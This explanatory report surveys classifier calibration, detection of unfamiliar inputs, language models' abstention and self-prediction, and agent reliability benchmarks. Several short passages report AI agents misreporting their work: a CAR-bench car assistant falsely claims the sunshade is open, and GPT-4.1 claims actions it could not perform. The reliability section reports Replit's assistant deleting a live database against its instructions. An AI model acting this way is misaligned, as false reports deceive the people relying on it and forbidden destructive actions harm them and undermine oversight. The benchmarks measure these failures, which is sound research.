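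Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier divides the whole space of possible pictures among its categories, so each category gets a region far larger than the part its training photographs occupy. A picture deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it is nothing like those photographs.

They also tried retraining the networks with an added category for fooling images. With digits, new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. With AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence for new fooling images from 88% to 12%, perhaps because computer-generated patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

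The researchers searched for these pictures, so the results show only that high confidence on meaningless inputs is possible. The 91% average confidence on random noise is better evidence that it is common, because Hendrycks and Gimpel did not search for noise that would raise it.

### Calibration on familiar and shifted data

Networks can be overconfident on familiar data too. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared classifiers on small photographs from 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had a calibration error of 4.9 percentage points, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had an error of 16.5 points. They suggest that once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

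Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the cat's scores of 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 94% to 74%. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy does not change. They chose T using familiar examples kept out of training, and this cut the larger network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3.

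The correction is much less effective when the data change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. One method was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights. The table gives the median calibration error across the corruptions and the error that the worst quarter exceeded.

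| Method | Median | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Every method's calibration worsened as the corruption became more severe, but ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Even ensembles did badly on a harder problem, in which classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were also given sequences from 60 other classes. Fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

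Some later designs are better calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that Vision Transformers and a design called MLP-Mixer were accurate and well calibrated. Their calibration also worsened more slowly on corrupted pictures. The amount of training data does not seem to explain this. One older design had a calibration error of about 1.8 points after temperature scaling, whether it was initially trained on 1.3 million or 300 million pictures.

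Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer classifiers tended to be underconfident on familiar pictures, whereas older ones had tended to be overconfident. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its calibration error was 9.4 percentage points. On corrupted pictures, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration improved. This is good for users, but it happens partly because the models' initial underconfidence offsets their failure to lower their confidence enough.

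Temperature scaling can remove that safety margin. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar pictures from 9.4 points to 1.6, but raised that of another new model, EVA, by 3.4 points on the most heavily corrupted pictures. The ranking of designs also did not carry over to medical images, on which Hekler and colleagues found convolutional networks consistently better calibrated than transformers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that the problem persisted in models for satellite images. When cloud obscured the images, one model had a calibration error of 40.0 points without temperature scaling and 40.3 with it.

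### Ways to detect an unfamiliar input

A separate test could flag unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest one, which flags an input if the network's highest confidence is below some threshold. This can work even if the confidence is badly calibrated, as long as it is usually lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The digit network was 91% confident about noise, but a random digit still got a higher confidence than a random piece of noise 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The method did much worse, at 61%, when a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles received text from blogs.

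Another method looks at the features that the network extracts before it calculates its scores. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper, measures how far an input's features h(x) are from the average features μ_c of the nearest category c:

distance = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary. For a single feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of (6 / 2)² = 9. The method assumes that each category forms a bell-shaped cluster and that unfamiliar inputs fall outside all the clusters.

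But nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task doesn't require. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the distance method separated familiar pictures from pictures of dogs only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

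Ensembles can detect unfamiliar inputs if their members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. But networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, so disagreement isn't guaranteed. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures against three networks of different designs. For 231 of the 1,000 categories, they found a picture that the networks assigned to that category with an average confidence of at least 90%. Li, Lu and colleagues add that more training data leaves less room for disagreement, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. When they tested a related method that considers many plausible settings of the last layer's weights, detection got worse as the training set grew.

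The last approach adds outliers to the training data and teaches the network to give them equal confidence in every category. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reports that the cues learned this way also work on unfamiliar data from other sources. How well they work depends on how similar the new outliers are to those used in training. In a variant by Li, Lu and colleagues, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in "other", but often failed to put hamsters and mice there.

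Training on outliers can also make a network too cautious. In another of their tests, this training improved the detection of most new categories but lowered accuracy by more than 10% when familiar categories appeared in an unfamiliar form.

### Are the detectors answering the right question?

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder than early results suggested. In 2017 a method called ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar pictures that went undetected from 34.7% to 4.3% on one benchmark, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures (*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*). But when Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on a range of unfamiliar pictures with the same kind of threshold, methods based on confidence missed more than 60% of the pictures on average.

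"Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions" argues that a network's confidence and the distance between features don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Low confidence means the network can't easily choose between its categories, which also happens with familiar pictures. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. Confidence could distinguish these photographs from pictures of new categories only about 60% of the time. Distance between features has a similar problem, because an input can have unusual features without coming from a new source of data.

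Larger models trained on more data do better, but progress is slow. To estimate the best possible result, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a detector on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. On the hardest test, their detector had an error of more than 5% even with the largest model's features. They overstate this result by calling the error irreducible, because their detector could draw only a linear boundary, and a more flexible one might separate some of the pictures that theirs could not.

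*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) supports the view that no single method is enough. It tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, mostly in a simulated lunar lander, and different detectors did best on different faults, such as a stuck thruster control or a change in the physics. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in detection to the detector telling data sets apart. Unfamiliar test pictures often come from a different collection, so a detector can score well by recognising the collection's image format, much as Zech's network recognised the hospital.

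### The limits of detection

No detector can catch every kind of novelty. Any useful detector accepts some inputs as familiar, and a new source of data might produce only inputs that it accepts. For example, if a new disease looked exactly like pneumonia on an X-ray, no detector could recognize it as new from the image alone.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) makes this kind of limit precise. It proves that, in some settings, no method can be guaranteed to come close to the best possible detector, however many familiar examples it learns from. It also shows that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice, and identifies cases where detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a looser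 definition of learning, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Designers can therefore still build useful detectors, but they have to make assumptions about what sort of novelty to expect.

Even a detector that perfectly identified unfamiliar inputs would miss some mistakes and flag some correct answers. Suppose a hospital's model reads 900 scans from a familiar scanner and gets 5% wrong, then reads 100 from a new scanner and gets 15% wrong. A detector that flags exactly the 100 new scans catches 15 of the 60 mistakes. It misses the 45 on familiar scans and sends doctors 85 scans that the model read correctly.

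A hospital with a new scanner would probably prefer a model that reads the scans correctly to one that only flags them as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that these goals conflict, because engineers design networks to give the same answer when an object's lighting or position changes. The better this works, the less the network's output reveals about such changes. Flagging makes more sense when the model has no label for a disease, since any answer it could give would be wrong.

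## Can language models tell what they do not know or cannot do?

A chatbot can warn its users in words, whereas a classifier with a fixed set of labels cannot even decline to answer. But a chatbot needs several abilities to give useful warnings. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, the model has to judge whether the date it is about to give is right. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog but leaves out the weight that determines the dose, the model has to notice that it can't answer yet. An agent asked to repair a program should be able to estimate whether it will succeed before it starts changing files. Researchers test these abilities separately because a model can have one without the others.

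### Confidence in an answer

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked language models to answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. When the questions were suitably formatted, larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but poorly calibrated on new ones.

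Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a model that has only learned to predict text should be roughly calibrated. If its probabilities for a large group of likely statements were all somewhat too high, scaling them down would reduce its training error, so training should remove the bias. Later reinforcement learning does not correct such a bias, because it rewards good answers instead of accurate predictions of text. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model's calibration error on multiple-choice questions was 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 7.4 points after it.

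### Why guessing pays

Calibration alone does not make a model admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64, but also gives 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

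Their remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. With confidence p, an answer is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. For a model that is 80% confident, answering is worth 0.2 points at the 75% threshold but loses a full point at the 90% threshold.

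The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model should do to maximise its score. Experiments that change the reward are better evidence that incentives cause the guessing. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for abstaining. Answering then earns more reward on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds c, which is Kalai's rule with c as the threshold.

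A standard training method often failed with this reward. In one case the model learned to abstain every time, and then it no longer produced any right answers to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems.

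They trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when told to be very optimistic and 8.9% when told to be careful. Its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In effect, of every 73 answers it withheld, about 70 would have been wrong. Evidently, a small model could predict quite well when it was likely to fail, once training rewarded it for acting on those predictions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" greatly reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

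### Results when errors cost points

The AI-testing company Artificial Analysis created *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. This is Kalai's scheme with a threshold of 50%.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 33. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Since most models score lower on the new version, the improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

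The most knowledgeable model does not have the highest net score. The table includes some figures worked out from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026, older version) | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

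When Claude Fable 5.1 does not get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-ninth for Gemini 4 Carbon. The last column can also mislead, because a model that never answered would score a perfect 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it must get fewer than half the questions right.

### Questions that have no answer

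*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others depend on personal opinion, recent events or a missing detail, such as a dog's weight. The researchers made some maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A model could pass by expressing doubt, asking for clarification or pointing out the problem.

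The 20 models tested did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never abstained when they should have on a set of medical questions. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was hardly better at abstaining than the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions solved more problems, but their rate of correct abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even in maths and science, which their training had emphasised. Giving one of them more tokens to reason with made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and worsened it on one data set. The chains of thought often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer.

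A likely cause is that this kind of training uses only problems with definite answers. In another family of models, abstention mostly improved during the early stages of further training, then got worse after a stage that rewarded checkable answers. This fits the argument about guessing, but the evidence on reasoning training comes mainly from two models from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied how much it reasoned.

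Later work suggests that the damage is reversible. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example can change when a reasoning model abstains. Arora's model had trained only on maths, but its cautious setting also worked on AbstentionBench. It scored 0.677 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and needless abstentions, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

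Current models still vary widely in how well they recognize what they don't know. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, used language models to turn Arctic research papers into 194 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to abstain. They asked every question in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. The tested models did not see the papers. The shares of right and wrong answers below are derived from the published scores.

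| Model | Right, when possible | Wrong, when a right answer was available | Abstained, when a right answer was available | Abstained, when none was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average across eight models, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if a right answer was available, which is harsh because a model that does not know the answer should abstain whether or not the right answer is listed. Astra's caution was very selective. When a right answer was available and Astra chose an option, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with 58% for Sol.

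But when the right answer was removed, Astra still chose a wrong option 26% of the time. A model that knew the Arctic finding would have rejected all the options, so Astra must often have picked the most plausible one. Some of the questions may also be faulty, since no Arctic specialist checked them.

How often a model answers unanswerable questions also depends on the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose an option in 90% of the Arctic questions that had no right answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), it answered 17% to 54% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the source benchmark, while Qwen models answered 90% to 100%.

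### Predicting success at a task

Before an agent starts a task, it can judge its chance of success only from the task description. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not.

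They then offered models a series of nine paid contracts. A model earned $1 for solving a task, lost $1 for failing, and could decline. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had started to require higher confidence before accepting a contract, but it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve.

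All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates, so the poor results came from the estimates. Telling an agent that mistakes carry a large penalty may therefore not make it careful. If it puts its chance of success at 90%, it will reasonably go ahead even when the penalty for an error is several times the reward for a success.

Experience within a task did not reliably help either. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 500 software repairs and gave a new estimate after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the attempt tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made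 by reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. An agent asked for an ordinary review may defend what it has just done.

The gap between predicted and actual success persisted in October 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured it on command-line tasks at 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On harder tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. Image classifiers behave similarly on corrupted photographs.

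Some of language models' apparent ability to predict their own failures comes from how researchers measure it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small Qwen agent on simulated household tasks. At the start of all 64 tasks in one trial, the agent put its chance of success at exactly 50%, so its estimates contained no information about which tasks it would fail. But when the researchers pooled its estimates from every step, the score for discrimination between failed and successful attempts was 0.78. Failed and successful attempts differ in length, so a formula that lowers confidence at each step can score as well as a real signal. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a task can use only the estimate made at the start.

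### When a tool is missing

An agent cannot do some tasks, however skilled it is, because it lacks a necessary tool or piece of information. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests a simulated car assistant with 58 tools for jobs such as opening windows and planning routes. The assistant must follow 19 rules, including one that the sunshade must be open before the sunroof is opened. In 90 of the 240 tasks, the researchers removed something essential: a tool, one of a tool's settings, or the information that a tool would normally return. The agent passed these tasks if it told the driver what it could not do.

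In an example on the CAR-bench website, the driver wants the sunroof half open, but the tool for moving the sunshade is missing. The agent opens the sunroof anyway and reports that the sunshade is fully open.

Each model attempted every task three times.

| Model | Passed on a single attempt | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 74% | 52% |
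| Qwen3-32B | 43% | 62% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 45% | 31% |

GPT-5 failed 18% of the tasks on all three attempts. If its failures were spread at random over the tasks, it would fail all three attempts only about 2% of the time (0.26³) and pass all three about 41% of the time (0.74³). Asking the same model again is therefore a poor safeguard, as it is for the METR tasks that agents either always or never solved.

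Kirmayr and colleagues examined the tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did not pass consistently. In about 40% of GPT-4.1's failures, it claimed to have done something it could not do. In about 70% of GPT-5's failures, it left something out, such as the fact that it could not do a weather check the rules required. Omissions like this can be harder to catch, because a driver who is told the sunshade is open can look up and see that it is closed, but has no way to notice a missing weather check.

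These figures slightly understate what the models can do, because another language model played the driver and its mistakes alone spoiled 8 of the 90 tasks when GPT-5 attempted each one five times. The models are from 2025, though the best score on the website's updated set of tasks is still 60%.

An ordinary program can compare a planned action with the list of available tools, so this warning does not have to come from the language model. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an entry to a CAR-bench competition in which the model proposes actions and fixed code makes the decisive checks. This approach suits a car because the manufacturer can list all of its tools and rules, but it would not help with a question about an obscure fact.

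### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have found signals inside language models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a method that separates a network's internal activity into many directions that each tend to respond to one concept. Some directions became active when the prompt named a basketball player, film, city or song that the model had facts about, and others became active when the model had no facts about the name.

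These directions affected what the models wrote. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" direction, a model declined questions about familiar people and places, and when they strengthened a "known" direction, it invented details about unfamiliar ones.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model seems to decline to answer by default. The signals that lead it to decline are active unless it recognises the name in the question, which activates other signals that suppress them. The name Michael Jordan suppresses the default, so the model says that he plays basketball. An invented name such as Michael Batkin leaves the default in place, so the model says that it does not know.

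The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model lacked information about his papers. The model then had to complete the sentence with some title, and a famous one in the right field was likely.

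Recognising a name is therefore a shortcut for judging whether the model knows an answer. It usually works, because the training text tends to contain many facts about the people it mentions often. It fails on minor facts about famous people.

Whether a model recognizes a name cannot explain why it overlooks the dog's missing weight, so explaining that error requires a different signal. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often don't. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for separate internal directions for ambiguous questions, limits of knowledge and safety.

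### Better warnings than MYCIN's?

MYCIN could not have warned a physician about its advice on cholera, because the program had no representation of dehydration or death. Language models often contain the information needed for such a warning. This is an improvement because developers can train a model to act on that information, whereas MYCIN's builders would have had to notice the missing concept and add it by hand. The best models of late 2026 already decline to answer most of the factual questions they would get wrong.

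Users cannot yet generally rely on such warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained on the Arctic questions, and agents still overestimate their chances on long tasks. Training a model to report its uncertainty helps only if its internal signal reflects that uncertainty. In the Karpathy case the signal was wrong, so a model that reported it faithfully would have been just as confident.

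## Do more capable models become less brittle in every sense?

A model that learns to say "I don't know" more often may still change its answer when someone rewords the question. To find out whether such weaknesses shrink together, researchers have to measure several of them on the same models, and few have done so.

HELM, a benchmark that Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford released in 2022, scored 30 language models on seven metrics, including accuracy, calibration and robustness to small changes such as typos. More accurate models were usually more robust, but robustness here meant accuracy on the worst version of each question, so the two scores would tend to rise together anyway. One exception was a model with 530 billion parameters, whose accuracy on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when scored on the worst versions. More accurate models were better calibrated on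 some sets of questions but worse calibrated on others.

### Splitting reliability into parts

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, ran a more detailed study of AI agents. They divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. A New York City chatbot lacked this in 2024, when it gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who had asked the same question. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions each time, in a similar order and at a similar cost.
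- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the task, a tool fails, or data arrive in another format.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does. In 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this.

Robustness mostly concerns irrelevant changes, and predictability concerns failure without warning. The study does not test for knowledge cliffs or for transfer to new sources of data, so it covers only two of the four kinds of brittleness.

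The first version of the study tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. An agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and leaving out the faulty tasks improved almost every agent's predictability.

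Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of its data. After each task, they asked for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score is a plain average:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

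### How much did each part improve?

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, writes that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark (GAIA) and one-seventh as fast on the customer-service benchmark (τ-bench). These figures fit the study badly. Since reliability gained more on τ-bench, they could be right only if accuracy rose more than 3.5 times as fast there as on GAIA. Kahn may have swapped the two benchmarks.

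Reliability improved unevenly. Calibration got noticeably better, and newer agents broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained common. The ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

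Most agents handled failing tools and new formats well, but rewording still caused large drops for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request does less damage on τ-bench because the agent has few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a misread request can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. Accuracy jumped again, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. This version also fixed two problems. One was that some agents could find GAIA's answers, for instance by browsing to an online copy. If the stronger agents did this more often, the earlier results overstated the growth in accuracy.

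The other problem was the formula for outcome consistency, which gave a task zero unless all five attempts had the same outcome. The new formula is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that an agent solves four times out of five now scores 0.36.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists updated scores for 15 agents. The table compares the average scores of the five least accurate agents with those of the five most accurate.

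| | Least accurate five | Most accurate five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Same outcome on each attempt | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Same order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The more accurate group does better on every row, but the size of the gain varies widely. Among the reliability measures, calibration improves the most, and much of that improvement could come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that reported 85% confidence on every task would have a calibration score of 0.48 if it succeeded on 33% of tasks and 0.92 if it succeeded on 77%.

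The confidence of the most accurate agents was also less informative than their calibration suggests. Rabanser and colleagues base predictability on the Brier score:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The five most accurate agents averaged 0.81. An agent with the same accuracy that simply reported 77% confidence every time would score about 0.82. Someone who already knew these agents' average success rates would therefore have gained little from asking how confident they were.

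### The ceiling effect

High accuracy can improve several reliability scores automatically. Suppose a model is always 100% confident, has the same chance of failing on every attempt, and makes twice as many mistakes when someone rewords the task. These are its scores on a hard test and an easy one:

| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 99% |
| Accuracy after rewording | 60% | 98% |
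| Calibration | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Consistency over many attempts | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model can look well calibrated, consistent and robust on an easy test even if it is as prone to overconfidence as on a harder one and rewording still doubles its mistakes. The same illusion arises if an old model scores 80% on a benchmark and its successor scores 99%. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, stays at 0.5, the level of chance, but is harder to measure when there are few failures. A model with 99% accuracy on GAIA's 165 tasks would fail only one or two.

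Outcome consistency also rises when accuracy is very low, because an agent that nearly always fails gets nearly the same outcome every time. The least accurate agent in the tracker solved 16.7% of tasks and had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. The least consistent agent, at 0.55, solved 50.3%.

Testers can reduce these effects by using harder tasks or by comparing models with the same accuracy. Three agents in the tracker had accuracies between 79% and 80%, but their scores for repeating actions in the same order ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, and their discrimination ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.66. These differences support Rabanser and colleagues' response to the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty, but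 argue that current agents are far from 100%.

Comparing rates of improvement has a different problem, which makes reliability look worse. The five least accurate agents already had an average reliability of 0.73, so they could gain at most 27 points. The five most accurate averaged 0.85, which is 12 points higher, or about a quarter of the 44-point difference in accuracy. Measured by distance from a perfect score, however, the more accurate group has 2.9 times fewer errors and a reliability shortfall 1.8 times smaller, so reliability still lags, but by much less. Fractions such as a half or a seventh therefore depend on the scale as well as on the agents.

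### Do the remaining errors become more random?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether models make the same mistakes each time or different ones. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, a model that picks C every time has a bias towards C. One that keeps switching between options has high variance. The paper splits a model's error accordingly and measures how much of it is random:

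error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

In the paper's experiments, errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size was mixed, but larger models were more incoherent in several settings. In an artificial task, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

A model's incoherence can rise even as it makes fewer random errors, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. For example, an older model might have an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance. If its successor has 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance, its total error is only 0.10, but its incoherence has risen from 25% to 60% because bias fell faster than variance.

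Random and systematic errors need different remedies. Taking a majority vote over several attempts can remove random mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time. Developers may be able to find and fix a systematic mistake, whereas a random one is hard even to reproduce.

These results are compatible with the METR data, in which most agents' repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. An agent that fails five times in five different ways has perfect outcome consistency by Rabanser and colleagues' measure, but its errors are highly incoherent. Data that record only success or failure cannot distinguish this agent from one that fails the same way every time.

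### By-product or bottleneck?

On one reading of the evidence, brittleness fades as a by-product of greater capability. The more accurate agents in the tracker did better on every measure in the table, and tool faults have become a minor problem. By late 2026 the best models also declined to answer most of the factual questions they would otherwise have got wrong, and METR's time horizons were still growing quickly. Fewer mistakes may be enough for a user who checks every result.

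The other reading is that average skill is improving faster than dependability. This is most convincing for consistency and discrimination, which have improved little, and less so for calibration and following rules. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports on a November study of 12 models and 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra came first, but even the best agents failed nearly four in ten tasks, and 15.7% of attempts involved a safety failure. Agents were still undependable on those tasks, but a single set of results cannot show whether dependability is improving more slowly than skill.

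A test of easy questions also found lapses. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. A model can get such a score despite very high average accuracy, since one with a 99.9% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would get 100 attempts in a row right only about 90% of the time. The exam measures only consistency, so it cannot show whether other weaknesses are shrinking too.

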